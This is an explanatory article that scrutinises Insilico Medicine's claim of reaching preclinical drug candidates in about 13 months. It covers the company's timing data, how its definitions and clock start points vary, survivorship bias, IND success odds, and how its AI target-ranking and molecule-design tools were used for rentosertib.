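# Insilico Medicine's claim that AI and China have cut drug development to about one year

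## What the chief executive said and what "about one year" measures

In July 2026 Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive of Insilico Medicine, told Reuters that his company now finds a preclinical candidate in about a year, compared with more than four years traditionally. A preclinical candidate is the molecule a company chooses, from all those its team makes and tests, for the last safety studies before human trials. Insilico uses artificial intelligence to find molecules in the body that a drug might act on, and to design compounds that act on them. Zhavoronkov credited the speed to this AI combined with research in China. The "about one year" does not include human trials or the regulator's decision, which come later.

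Laurie Chen of Reuters conducted the interview at Insilico's research site in Shanghai. Other outlets reprinted the Reuters text, including the Indian site Medical Dialogues, where Farhat (2026) posted it as *Insilico Says AI, China Research Model Cuts Drug Development Timeline*. Zhavoronkov said the traditional approach takes about 4.5 years (54 months) to reach a candidate, and that a drugmaker with a research laboratory in China saves two of those years, which leaves 30 months. With AI added, he said, the typical time is 13 months, and "our record is nine months to a developmental candidate". (Insilico uses "developmental candidate" and "preclinical candidate" for the same thing.) Only the 13-month and nine-month figures describe Insilico's own programmes, while the two longer ones are Zhavoronkov's estimates for other companies.

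Zhavoronkov had given much the same figures a month earlier in an interview with Jason Chau of The Wall Street Journal, which the Hindustan Times republished. He put large drugmakers outside China at about four and a half years and Chinese firms at roughly two and a half, and the article gave as little as nine months for Insilico with AI. The 13 months he cited in July was also an existing company figure. Insilico scientists had already given it as the company's average in *AI Meets IPF*, a post about their trial of a lung drug.

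### The company

Zhavoronkov, a Latvian-born computer scientist, founded Insilico in 2014 out of an incubator at Johns Hopkins University. The company first planned to sell drugmakers software that finds new biological clues to disease. Drugmakers' executives said they needed molecules, according to Mint's *This biotech used AI to make a new pain drug*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal profile from December 2026, and Zhavoronkov turned to building a pipeline of drugs instead. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists revenue of $106.3 million for the first half of 2026, with 97% from drug discovery and pipeline development and 2.5% from software. The company licenses its drug candidates to larger firms, develops some jointly, and runs discovery projects on targets that partners choose. The candidates are in effect its products, and the 13 months are the time it takes to produce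 one.

The company's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025. *InSilico at forefront of AI drug development* (Li, 2026) called it the city's largest biotech listing of that year. Insilico does its AI research in Montreal and Abu Dhabi and its experiments in China, where outside laboratories make the compounds and run the early tests for its chemists in Shanghai. Zhavoronkov told Reuters that more than 90% of revenue comes from Western pharmaceutical companies. China's national insurance pays less for very novel drugs, which makes Western licences far more lucrative. By the time of the interview, Insilico had named 31 candidates in six years. The total had reached 33 by mid-August, and no regulator had approved any of them for sale.

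Zhavoronkov also told Reuters that AI might replace some of the company's own staff: "I can probably displace 40% easily on the software side". The 40% refers only to software work, and he added that the firm is retraining engineers and bench scientists to manage AI benchmarks and robots. He used a round figure of 400 people, but Insilico Medicine counted 333 employees and consultants on 30 June.

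### From a target to an approved drug

The search for a candidate has four stages, which Insilico defines in the notes to its pipeline chart. Researchers first identify a target, a protein or other molecule that plays a key part in a disease, and check that a drug could bind to it and change what it does. They then screen compounds against the target, and any compound with measurable activity is a hit. Chemists turn hits into leads by making them more potent and more selective for the target, and by improving how they behave in the body. In the last stage, lead optimisation, they refine the leads until one molecule is sufficiently effective, safe and practical to manufacture. The 13 months end on the day the company names that molecule as its candidate.

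Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, went through these stages before the company quoted its present average. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico's software identified a protein called TNIK that researchers had not linked to the disease. A second AI system proposed molecules to block it, and chemists made and tested nearly 80 of them before choosing one. Mint reports that the whole process took 18 months.

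The steps after a candidate is named are slower and cost more. They begin with investigational new drug (IND)-enabling studies, the formal toxicity tests and manufacturing work that a regulator requires before anyone can give the compound to a person. Human trials can start once the regulator grants IND clearance. Phase I tests safety and dose, usually in a small number of healthy volunteers or patients, and measures how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. Phase II gives the drug to a limited group of patients to look for side effects and first signs of benefit. Phase III is a controlled comparison in a larger group at many hospitals, and it has to produce enough data to judge statistically whether the drug works and is safe. A regulator then reviews the whole file and decides whether to approve the drug.

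Reuters put the time from candidate to market at five to seven years in China and at least eight to ten in the West. Even the Chinese range is 4.5 to 6.5 times as long as the 13 months. Most programmes also fail. Zhavoronkov told investors on Insilico's August 2026 earnings call that a programme starting from a novel target has historically had less than a 1% chance of reaching approval (transcript in Insilico Medicine, 2026).

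Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, does not claim that AI shortens the trials. Late in 2026 he took the company's new pain pill as a test subject in an Abu Dhabi hospital, where staff applied electric shocks and a chilli patch and drew blood 32 times in less than a week. He told The Wall Street Journal afterwards that anyone who has not been through a drug study can have a rosy dream that AI will disrupt such studies, but "in reality, no freaking way". Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration, also said in the article that Mint reprinted that companies cannot prove safety and efficacy any faster.

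### What counts as a candidate

The claim depends on what Insilico counts as a preclinical candidate. In a footnote to its interim report, the company defines the term as a molecule that has come through target validation, hit identification, lead generation and lead optimisation, and that it has selected for IND-enabling studies. It selects molecules based on potency, selectivity, pharmacokinetics (how the drug moves through the body over time), safety margins and how readily the molecule could become a product.

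The team needs to know how strongly the compound binds to its target, how little it affects other proteins, and its ADMET profile (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity). It tests whether the compound works in animals with a version of the disease and takes a first look at toxicity in several species. Zhavoronkov said on the August call that Insilico Medicine's standard usually includes 28-day toxicity studies in at least two species. In crowded fields, he said, the company sometimes uses four and also makes its competitors' molecules. The 28-day studies are "non-GLP", meaning they do not follow good laboratory practice, the quality rules that regulators require for the formal safety tests in the next stage.

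A recent example of such a package is the one for ISM0900, an oral compound that Insilico named as a candidate in August 2026. It is meant to lower lipoprotein(a), a particle in the blood that raises the risk of heart disease. Insilico reported that the compound blocks assembly of the particle, works better in non-human primates than a rival drug, muvalaplin, and has wide safety margins. The evidence was all preclinical, so the effective dose the company gave for people is a projection.

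Insilico defends the milestone as an industry standard that covers the whole phase its AI directly influences. This seems reasonable for judging whether software speeds up the design of molecules, since the software does not run the trials. But no regulator certifies a candidate, so the developer decides when a molecule qualifies and could reach the milestone sooner by requiring less evidence. Two companies that each report taking a year to reach a candidate may therefore have done different amounts of work.

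Licensing brings some outside scrutiny. Zhavoronkov told investors that 60 to 100 or more people usually review a molecule before a buyer signs. This is the seller's account, and it can apply only to molecules that buyers have looked at.

### How the wording moved

Zhavoronkov speaks of a "developmental candidate" in the quotation, but the first line of the Reuters text says Insilico is cutting "drug development timelines to about one year", and the Medical Dialogues headline also uses "drug development". Another outlet ran the same text under a headline with "drug discovery", which is closer to what he said, since discovery usually means the work that ends with a candidate. "Development" commonly means either the whole process of bringing a drug to market or the part that comes after discovery. A reader who stopped at the first line could fairly conclude that Insilico takes a drug from idea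 to market in a year. The later paragraphs rule that out by giving the additional years needed to reach the market and noting that none of the company's drugs has been approved.

Some retellings were more careful. The Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad stated in *تسريع تطوير أدوية جديدة بمساعدة الذكاء الاصطناعي* that the timeline covers early discovery and the choice of a candidate, but not trials, manufacturing or regulatory review. Insilico Medicine (2026) was just as clear in an April release, which called the 4.5 years from target to candidate "the early phase" of a process that lasts more than a decade.

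Fortune (2026) made a similar error to the one in the Reuters opening. Its January 2026 profile reported that Insilico got its lung drug "to clinical trials in just 18 months". The company took 18 months to choose the molecule, and the IND-enabling studies still had to be done before the first volunteer could be dosed, so Fortune's figure leaves out a whole stage.

Reuters also understated rentosertib's progress, writing in July that the drug had advanced to Phase II. Insilico Medicine (2026) had announced the start of its Phase III trial on 7 July, about two weeks before the Reuters report, although no patient took the drug in that trial until September (City News Service, *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026).

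The starting point also varies, and this matters more for the 13-month figure. Zhavoronkov did not give Reuters a starting point, but elsewhere the company and journalists who interviewed him have used at least two.

| Source | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, July 2026 | Unspecified | Developmental candidate | 13 months typically, nine at best |
| Hindustan Times, June 2026 | Identifying a novel target | "Preclinical trials" | 4.5 years at large drugmakers elsewhere, 2.5 at Chinese firms |
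| *AI Meets IPF* | Project initiation | Clinical candidate | 13 months on average |
| Insilico Medicine, interim report, August 2026 | Target discovery | Preclinical candidate | 12 to 18 months on average |
| Fortune, January 2026 | Unspecified | Clinical trials | 18 months, for rentosertib |

"Target discovery" and "project initiation" can be months apart, because a company can spend months finding and validating a target before it opens a project to make a drug against it. Insilico's pain programme shows how large the gap could be. Feng Ren, co-chief executive with Zhavoronkov, told investors in August that after the software had found the target, the team spent eight months validating it, partly by breeding mice without the gene and checking that they felt less pain. The team then used AI to turn an early test compound into an oral drug. Those eight months take up more than half of a typical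 13 if the clock starts at target discovery, but they aren't counted if it starts when the chemistry does.

A partnered programme raises a similar doubt. Insilico Medicine reports that it named a candidate for the Chinese drugmaker Hisun eight months after the two companies signed their agreement, a month less than the record Zhavoronkov gave Reuters. The project may have begun before the contract, or the record may cover only the company's own drugs. When a partner supplies the target, the timeline may also include little target discovery. Insilico says the 4.5-year baseline starts at target identification, so comparing it with a 13-month figure that starts later would overstate the time saved.

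## The company's own records of how long its programmes took

In February 2025, Insilico released its fullest account of its own speed, with timings for 22 preclinical candidates it had named between 2021 and 2024. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* (2025) reports that the company took about 13 months and made about 70 molecules, on average, to reach each candidate. The quickest programme took nine months and the slowest 18. Zhavoronkov gave Reuters the same figures of 13 and nine months in July 2026, so both describe work that ended at least a year and a half earlier.

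The figures may be older than that. Zhavoronkov told the investment bank TD Cowen (2025) in June 2025 that the company decided to time its programmes after it had named nine candidates in 2022. At that point, he said, the shortest time was nine months, the longest 18 and the typical 13. If he remembered the order of events correctly, the typical time was 13 months for the early programmes and was still 13 months when the total had reached 22 and later 31. Insilico's pace may have stayed the same, or the figure may not have been recalculated.

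### Newer counts and an older average

The company's counts of candidates are up to date. Insilico Medicine's interim report counted 33 by 14 August 2026, including nine named that year. Its *Establishing Local R&D Loop in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported two more by the end of October, and its *AI Against Aging Target* (2026) announced the 36th on 4 December. The company therefore named 12 candidates in 2026, compared with 24 in the previous five years combined.

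This is a large rise in output, but it doesn't show that any programme went faster. A company can double its output by running twice as many projects at the same speed. Zhavoronkov told TD Cowen that a shortage of money had held the company back after 2022, and by mid-2026 it had about $585 million in cash and similar holdings.

Insilico now usually gives a range for the time per programme. In the release for its 32nd candidate, an eye drug named in July 2026, it put the average at 12 to 18 months, with 60 to 200 molecules made and tested per programme. The interim report has the same range, and the 13 months is near the bottom of it. A range this wide is an odd way to give an average. It also isn't a new measurement, since in April the company had attributed the same range to its internal programmes from 2021 to 2024.

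The molecule counts are also hard to reconcile. If the 22 programmes averaged 70 molecules and none needed fewer than 60, they made 1,540 in all, only 220 more than the minimum, so at most one programme can have needed 200. Either most programmes needed far fewer molecules than the top of the range suggests, or the range includes some later programmes that took more work. A mid-2025 release by Insilico Medicine also gave a different number of candidates for the same four years, 20 rather than 22.

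Insilico has published times for a handful of individual programmes, though not a full list that would let anyone recompute the average.

| Programme | Target | Start of the clock | Time to candidate | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (lung scarring) | TNIK | Target identification | About 18 months | Nearly 80 made |
| Cancer programme with Fosun Pharma | QPCTL | Unspecified | 9 months | Not given |
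| Garutadustat (bowel disease) | PHD1/2 | Unspecified | 12 months | Not given |
| ISM0676 (obesity) | GIPR | Project initiation | 14 months | Under 200 made |
| ISM0387 (brain and other cancers) | PRMT5 | Launch of a pilot scheme | Under 12 months | 90 screened |

If ISM0387 is counted as 12 months, these five also average 13 months. That is mildly reassuring, but Insilico chose which times to announce, and companies tend to announce the short ones. ISM0676 is a useful check because Insilico named it in 2026, after the period covered by the old average. It took 14 months, which is close to that average.

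The table also helps explain why the Hisun candidate came a month faster than the supposed nine-month record. The record can't be limited to the company's own drugs, because the nine-month programme was a joint one with Fosun Pharma. It seems more likely that work for Hisun began before the contract or that nobody updated the record.

### When the clock starts

In 2025, Insilico gave a range of 12 to 18 months, counted from "project initiation". Its 2026 interim report gave the same range but counted from the earlier point of "target discovery". Drug Target Review also reported 12 to 18 months, counted from target identification, in its July 2026 coverage of the company's new pain drug.

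An earlier start should give longer times, so the range could stay the same only if Insilico starts its projects before choosing a target, or if most of its projects need little target discovery. Both are true of some programmes. Zhavoronkov described rentosertib to TD Cowen as a timed experiment in starting from nothing. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) also counts its 18 months from target identification.

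ISM0387 is the easiest programme to check, because Insilico has published a start date. In May 2025 the company began a pilot scheme in Abu Dhabi with a local team of four. The plan was to choose a target by the end of September, find a first series of active compounds within 30 days and finish lead optimisation in under six months. Insilico announced the candidate on 23 April 2026, so its claim of "under 12 months" is accurate and includes the time spent choosing a target. If the company had counted from the end of September, it could have reported less than seven months for the same programme.

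In other projects, choosing the target is a separate step. Insilico and the drugmaker Servier announced a cancer partnership early in 2026. In October, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that within ten months they had chosen targets for two programmes and reached a first research milestone in one of them. If Insilico eventually names a candidate for Servier, the reported time could differ by months depending on whether it includes this opening period.

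The pain programme is the hardest to reconcile with the interim report. Its drug acts on a protein that Insilico calls Target Z and has not publicly identified. Insilico found the protein using PandaOmics, its target-finding software, which combined biological data with the scientific literature. Further analysis showed that cells involved in pain produce a lot of it. After eight months of validation and further work on the chemistry, Insilico named ISM9528 as its candidate in July 2026.

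On the August earnings call, Zhavoronkov said that a key result had come "almost two years ago". It showed that mice lacking the target, or given an injection that suppressed it, did better than mice on morphine (transcript in Insilico Medicine (2026)). That puts the result around the autumn of 2024, some 20 months before the company named the candidate. Insilico must have discovered the target before then. If the result came at the end of the eight months of validation, the programme took about 28 months from target discovery to the naming of the candidate.

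Both 20 and 28 months are longer than the 18 months at the top of Insilico's range. One slow programme can't disprove an average, and these dates rest on a remark made from memory. The programme could also have taken 13 months from project initiation, if the company opened the project in mid-2025 after most of the biology was done. But Target Z can't have gone from discovery to candidate within 12 to 18 months, the range Insilico was quoting, counted from target identification, when it announced the drug. Most likely, Insilico counts the 13-month average from the opening of a project, as it wrote in 2025, and "target discovery" in the interim report is loose wording.

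### Projects that never produced a candidate

Every duration Insilico has published is for a project that produced a candidate. Projects that the company abandoned or is still running have no candidate date, so they cannot be included in the average. Leaving them out can make the average look much shorter, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a company starts ten projects on the same day. Six of them produce a candidate after 13 months. Two run into trouble and take 30 months, and the company abandons the last two after 18. If it publishes an average at the end of the second year, only the first six projects count, and the company can truthfully report 13 months. Half a year later the two slow projects finish, and the average over eight candidates rises to just over 17 months. That average still leaves out the abandoned projects, which together used 36 months of staff and laboratory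 time. Adding those months gives a total of 174, or nearly 22 months of work for each candidate.

The numbers are made up, and the real correction for Insilico may be small. But the slow projects matter more in a growing company like Insilico, because many of its projects are recent and only the quick ones among those have had time to finish. It is also unclear whether a project's total includes months when it sat idle. Zhavoronkov told TD Cowen that the company had to slow down after 2022 to save money.

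The 4.5 years that Insilico uses for comparison may have the same problem. If that figure also covers only successful projects, leaving out the failures distorts the comparison less than it distorts the 13 months. Outsiders could estimate the correction if they knew how many projects Insilico has started since 2021 and how many it gave up before naming a candidate.

### New targets and familiar ones

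The average also depends on which targets the company chooses. Zhavoronkov told investors in August that six of the 33 candidates were first-in-class and the other 27 best-in-class. A best-in-class drug has to beat other companies' molecules on a target they are already working on, so much of the biology is known at the start. He counts a drug as first-in-class if nobody else is working on its target for the diseases Insilico has in mind. This is a fairly generous definition, because the target may be familiar from other diseases.

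Insilico has a commercial reason for this mix. Zhavoronkov said that large drugmakers like new targets only once a Phase II trial has shown that the drug works. Insilico earns its money by licensing molecules to these companies, often before any trial. Zhavoronkov also told TD Cowen that Insilico needs up to 18 months for a complex new drug and can be quicker when less about it is new. He called the target in the nine-month programme "moderately novel".

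The ISM0387 programme had a particularly large head start. Its target, PRMT5, is an enzyme that some tumours depend on. Other researchers had already worked out how known inhibitors fit into it, and Insilico's chemists used those structures to design new inhibitors. The company had also named a candidate against the same enzyme, ISM1745, at the beginning of 2025. With ISM0387, it was mainly looking for a molecule that would reach the brain. Finishing in under a year with a small local team is still quick, but it is weak evidence of how long a new target would take.

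The mix of programmes could affect the average. If each of the six first-in-class programmes took 18 months, as rentosertib did, and each of the 27 others took 12, the average would be 13.1 months. With equal numbers of each, it would be 15. These durations are guesses, but they show that an average of 13 months is compatible with 18 months for a new target.

This affects the comparison with traditional research, because Zhavoronkov told TD Cowen that the 4.5 years applies "if the target is novel". It should then be compared with Insilico's own programmes for novel targets. Rentosertib took 18 months, which is a third of the traditional time, while 13 months would be less than a quarter. Target Z took 20 to 28 months from discovery, or just over a third to just over half. Even 28 months would be a considerable saving if the 4.5 years is right.

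More time on a new target doesn't remove the uncertainty about it. Carol Satler, who leads clinical development outside cancer at Insilico, discussed the pain drug ISM9528 with Foster in *Can AI uncover a new path to non-opioid pain relief?* In one test, researchers counted how often animals writhed over 30 minutes. Morphine roughly halved the number, and ISM9528 reduced it more. Satler declined to put a percentage on the difference because the experiments were short and used few animals, and she warned that such tests may not predict what happens in people.

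### Whether candidates pass the next safety studies

A company could reach candidates quickly by naming weak ones. Some of those would fail in the IND-enabling studies that come next, so the results of those studies are a useful check on the 13 months. Zhavoronkov told investors in August that no Insilico candidate had ever failed at this stage and that 13 had IND clearance. Citing a 2010 paper by Steven Paul, he said drugmakers normally lose about 30% of candidates at this stage. He also said his team was preparing for failures.

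In 2025 Insilico made a narrower claim, reported by Fierce Biotech, that every candidate had advanced to the IND-enabling stage except those it had voluntarily stopped for "strategic reasons". Starting IND-enabling studies is easier than passing them, and "strategic reasons" could cover many kinds of decision. Companies sometimes drop sound molecules because a rival is ahead or money is short. Insilico itself made its US application for rentosertib inactive after changing strategy, and the drug went on to Phase III in China. But a worrying safety result can also make a molecule a poor investment, and the company decides whether to call that a failure or a strategic choice.

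An ordinary company would have about a 0.8% chance (0.69¹³) of all 13 candidates passing. This assumes that each candidate has a 69% chance of passing, which is the industry figure in Paul's paper, and that one candidate's result doesn't affect another's. It also assumes that the 13 candidates with IND clearance are the only ones to have finished the studies.

Now suppose that two of the molecules dropped for strategic reasons had really failed. The record becomes 13 passes in 15, and the chance of doing at least that well is the sum of the chances of 13, 14 and 15 passes:

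105 × 0.69¹³ × 0.31² + 15 × 0.69¹⁴ × 0.31 + 0.69¹⁵ ≈ 8.1% + 2.6% + 0.4% ≈ 11%

The 105 is the number of ways to pick which two of the 15 fail, and the 15 is the number of ways to pick one. The result changes quickly with the number of hidden failures.

| Hidden failures assumed | Record | Chance of at least 13 passes at a 69% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 13 | 0.8% |
| One | 13 of 14 | 4% |
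| Two | 13 of 15 | 11% |
| Three | 13 of 16 | 22% |

There is no evidence that Insilico has hidden any failures, but enough candidates are unexplained that it is fair to ask whether it has. Of the 22 it had named by the end of 2024, at most 13 had IND clearance by mid-August 2026. At least nine (or seven, if the true number named was 20) had gone more than 19 months without it, though Zhavoronkov told TD Cowen that the formal safety studies usually take nine to 12 months. Some may have been waiting for money or a partner.

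The pain drug doesn't add to the 13 either. Insilico has given it to one person, Zhavoronkov himself, in an exploratory trial authorised in the United Arab Emirates. Feng Ren, his co-chief executive, hopes to apply for IND clearance in the second quarter of 2027.

The assumptions may also be wrong. Insilico's programmes share software, chemists and outside laboratories, so their results may be correlated. Familiar targets are less likely to cause unexpected safety problems, which would help a company with 27 best-in-class candidates. The 28-day animal studies that Insilico usually runs before naming a candidate may also catch some bad molecules that another company would find only later. If these factors raise the true pass rate to 90%, the chance of 13 passes in 13 is about 25%, and the result needs no special explanation.

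Regulators allowed thirteen of Insilico's candidates into human trials, which is evidence against the suspicion that the company saves time by nominating molecules before they are ready. It is much weaker evidence that Insilico's candidates are better than other developers', because that depends on what happened to the candidates it dropped.

### Who checks the numbers

Insilico has been listed in Hong Kong since December 2025, and the listing rules require its announcements to be accurate and not misleading. This gives the directors a reason to be careful, but it does not mean the exchange has checked how long a programme took. Insilico Medicine's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) carries the usual notice that the exchange takes no responsibility for the contents and makes no representation about their accuracy or completeness. Insilico Medicine's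 *Annual Report 2025* states that the company listed under Rule 8.05, which tests financial measures such as profit, revenue and market value.

Deloitte audits the company's annual accounts and carried out a more limited review of those for the first half of 2026. The range of 12 to 18 months appears in the management discussion, outside the financial statements. Auditors read the rest of an annual report for conflicts with the accounts but give no opinion on it, and the accounts contain no figure for the time from target to candidate.

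Insilico discloses more about its speed than it has to. Zhavoronkov told TD Cowen that investors should ask any AI drug company how many candidates it has, how long each took, how many molecules it made and what they cost. A full answer from Insilico would be a table of every discovery project since 2021, including abandoned ones. It would give the dates when the company identified each project's target, opened the project, made the first compound and named a candidate or stopped, along with any long pauses. It would also show whether the target was new, when the IND-enabling studies began and how they ended, and what data the company had when it dropped a molecule for strategic reasons.

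The company could do this without revealing its secrets by using code names like Target Z. An outside accountant could check the dates against laboratory contracts and invoices, which exist because Insilico pays other companies to make and test its compounds.

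## How AI shortens the search for a candidate

Insilico has disclosed much more about its methods than about its dates. The fullest account is *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024), which follows rentosertib, the drug for lung scarring, from the first ranking of targets to the first trials in healthy people. Zhavoronkov is the paper's last author. The team used two of the company's programs. PandaOmics ranks proteins as possible targets, and Chemistry42 proposes molecules that might act on the one the team chooses.

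### Ranking the targets

The search began with 15 public data sets on patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, 11 from lung tissue and four from blood. They record how active each gene is. Activity alone is a poor guide to a target, because disease changes the activity of many genes, and many of those changes are effects of the disease rather than causes. PandaOmics therefore also scores each gene on its connections to other genes involved in the disease and on information about it in publications, grant applications and clinical trials.

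One of the scores comes from random walks. The program starts at the disease in a large network of diseases, genes and other items, and follows the links at random many times. A gene that the walks often reach gets a high score, even if nobody has studied it for that disease. Each method produces a ranked list, and the program combines the lists.

People then narrowed the list by choosing filters. For this search they allowed only kinases and receptor kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group. The target also had to be fairly new and of a kind that a small molecule could block. TNIK ranked first among the kinases that met these conditions, not among all human genes. Insilico Medicine (2021) reported that the team started from 20 new targets for fibrosis before settling on one for the lung disease. The filters were sensible for a company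 that wanted to make a pill, but much of the narrowing came from these human choices.

Earlier research had already connected TNIK to several of the signalling pathways that drive scarring. Another group had reported that a TNIK inhibitor, KY-05009, stopped lung cancer cells from going through one of the changes seen in fibrosis. But nobody had studied the protein as a target for treating this disease. PandaOmics seems to have put together published clues that others had not acted on, which is useful because no scientist can read everything.

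Insilico tested the ranking method with what it calls a time machine. It trained the models only on data published before a certain date, then checked whether they picked out the targets that drugmakers later took up. This is a fair test of whether the software can predict the industry's interest. But drugmakers often become interested in targets that later fail in patients, so a good score doesn't show that the chosen targets work.

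The laboratory evidence for TNIK is more direct. In data from 32 diseased and 28 healthy lungs, the gene was more active in several cell types from the diseased lungs, including the cells that produce scar tissue. When the researchers reduced the amount of TNIK in lung cancer cells, the cells responded less to TGF-β, a protein that promotes scarring.

A computer can rank genes in far less time than a team of biologists would need to read the same material. Ren and colleagues don't estimate how long the biologists would have taken, so the time saved at this step is unknown. Checking a target in the laboratory takes as long as it did before, and took eight months for Target Z, the company's pain target.

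### Designing molecules

Chemistry42 needs the shape of the place where a drug should bind. Other researchers had already worked out the structure of TNIK from crystals of the protein. Like all kinases, TNIK has a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule from which it takes the phosphate group, and a compound that fills the pocket shuts the enzyme down. Ren and colleagues chose this well-established way to block the kinase.

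They gave the software two main requirements. A molecule had to form a hydrogen bond with a particular amino acid at the edge of the pocket, and it had to have a water-repelling part that would reach into a cavity at the back. The cavity varies more between kinases than the rest of the pocket does, so a molecule that fills it is less likely to block other kinases.

Thirty generative models then generated structures in parallel. Such models learn from existing drug-like molecules how to produce plausible new ones. Chemistry42 scored every structure on how well it fitted the pocket and met the two requirements. It lowered the scores of molecules that were too large, too greasy or too flexible, contained groups chemists prefer to avoid, or would be too hard to make. The models shared their structures and scores during the process, so each could build on the others' results.

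The limits on size and greasiness are rough substitutes for ADMET, since they help to exclude molecules that the body would absorb badly or break down quickly. They did not exclude all of them. The team picked compounds that were new, looked like reasonable drugs and seemed possible to make, and the first rounds of testing produced a series that bound TNIK at nanomolar concentrations. That is strong binding for such an early stage. But these compounds had three faults:

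- Extracts of human and mouse liver broke them down quickly.
- They blocked liver enzymes that the body uses to clear other medicines.
- They hardly dissolved in water.

Lead optimisation mostly meant correcting these faults. According to the company's 2021 announcement, the software now started from the molecules that had already succeeded instead of from the shape of the pocket. Chemists made the new versions and tested them in cells and animals, and the results guided the next designs. The process ended with rentosertib, which halves TNIK's activity at a concentration of 31 nanomolar. In a test against 430 kinases, with follow-up measurements on 42, it blocked TNIK more strongly than any other. It also blocked several others at higher concentrations, though most of those are involved in scarring too.

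This is good work, but Insilico started from a better position than it first suggested. In the 2021 announcement, which did not name the target, Zhavoronkov presented the drug as an answer to whether AI could design a molecule for a new target "that has no known inhibitors". TNIK had at least three known inhibitors, which Ren and colleagues compare with rentosertib, and published crystal structures showed how two of them bind in the pocket. Rentosertib appears to reach deeper into the back of the pocket than those two do, so it is not a copy. Still, the designers had a detailed structure of the site and examples of what binds there, which probably helped them succeed with so few compounds.

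### The route to nomination

According to Insilico Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Drug Discovery*, PandaOmics proposed TNIK in 2019 and the company named its candidate roughly 18 months later. Insilico announced the nomination on 24 February 2021, which puts the start at around August 2019. *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, also from Insilico, gives one date in between: chemists made the compound within a year of the target's selection. If so, they had it by about August 2020, leaving about six months for testing before the nomination.

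Insilico Medicine said the whole effort, which involved nearly 80 molecules, cost about $1.8 million for the lung disease, plus $800,000 for work on other kinds of fibrosis.

The tests themselves show why the last part of a programme is hard to hurry.

| Test | Result for rentosertib | Length of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cells from three patients | Halved a marker of scarring at 50 to 79 nanomolar | 8 days |
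| Mice with chemically damaged lungs | Scarred area fell by over half at the lowest dose and by over three-quarters at higher doses | 28 days |
| Mice with a blocked kidney | Less scar tissue in the kidney | 14 days |
| Repeated doses in mice to find a safe range | "Good safety profile", in the company's words | 14 days |

In the lung experiment, the researchers gave the mice bleomycin, a drug that scars the lungs, waited a week for the damage to develop, and then treated the animals for three weeks. The experiment takes four weeks regardless of how the compound was designed.

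These experiments may not all have come before February 2021. Insilico's two later accounts differ on whether the animal studies of lung, kidney and skin came before or after the nomination. The 2021 announcement is more reliable because the company wrote it at the time, and it reports that the compound had already worked in animals with the lung disease. Some of the other studies probably came later. The ethics approval number for a test of an inhaled version in rats appears to date from 2022.

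The only safety study in the announcement is the 14-day one in mice. If rentosertib had needed the longer studies that Insilico now usually runs before naming a candidate, it might have taken some weeks longer than 18 months.

### The 46-day experiment

Before rentosertib, Insilico was best known for going from designing molecules to testing them in 46 days, which Zhavoronkov and colleagues reported in 2019. They used an earlier model, GENTRL (generative tensorial reinforcement learning), to look for compounds that block DDR1, another kinase involved in scarring. According to the review *In silico Methods for Design of Kinase Inhibitors as Anticancer Drugs*, GENTRL rewarded molecules for being active against the target, easy to make and unlike those in papers and patents. The team made and tested six of its designs, and two blocked DDR1 at low nanomolar concentrations.

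The study attracted much attention, then criticism. Walters and Murcko (2020), in *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry*, objected that the best compound closely resembled ponatinib, a leukaemia drug already on the market. Walters worked for Relay Therapeutics, another drug developer, and Murcko sat on its board. Zhavoronkov and the Toronto chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik (2020) responded in the same journal with *Reply to 'Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry'*.

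The resemblance is not very surprising, because GENTRL's training data included known DDR1 inhibitors and other common kinase inhibitors, and a model that learns from successful molecules tends to produce similar ones. A medicinal chemist who knew the same molecules might well have thought of something similar, so the study is weak evidence that the model could invent what a person could not. This criticism doesn't change the fact that the team went from a computer model to tested compounds in 46 days.

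The 46 days, though, produced only a handful of active compounds from a single round of making and testing, which is far short of a candidate. The first active compounds against TNIK were at a similar stage, and they still had to become stable, soluble and safe. The 46-day figure is most useful as a hint of how long one round takes.

### Where the months go

A search for a candidate is a series of design-make-test cycles. Chemists design a batch of compounds, make them, test them and use the results to design the next batch. The time depends on the number of rounds and the length of each:

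weeks = (compounds ÷ compounds per round) × weeks per round

Insilico has not published the length or size of its rounds, so the figures for both here are assumptions. GENTRL's 46 days, about six and a half weeks, included building the model, so an ordinary round is assumed to take six weeks, with one to design the compounds and five to make and test them. Insilico's programmes averaged about 70 compounds, which makes seven rounds if each has ten. People in the industry often speak of thousands of compounds for a conventional project, and 2,500 compounds in batches of 100 would make 25 rounds.

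| | Rounds | Total at six weeks a round | Total if design took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 2,500 compounds | 25 | 150 weeks | 125 weeks |
| AI-guided, 70 compounds | 7 | 42 weeks | 35 weeks |

The conventional search takes almost three years and the AI-guided one less than ten months. Most of the difference comes from cutting the number of rounds from 25 to seven, which saves 108 weeks. Very little comes from designing molecules faster, since even instant design would take only 25 weeks off the conventional project. If AI makes a large difference to the schedule, it must be because its suggestions are good enough that chemists need fewer attempts.

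Making few compounds clearly saves money, but it is only indirect evidence of speed, and weaker evidence than Insilico's comparisons imply. A large drugmaker can put more chemists on a project and make 250 compounds at a time. It would then make 2,500 in ten rounds, or 60 weeks. It would spend far more money than the AI-guided team but take only 18 weeks longer.

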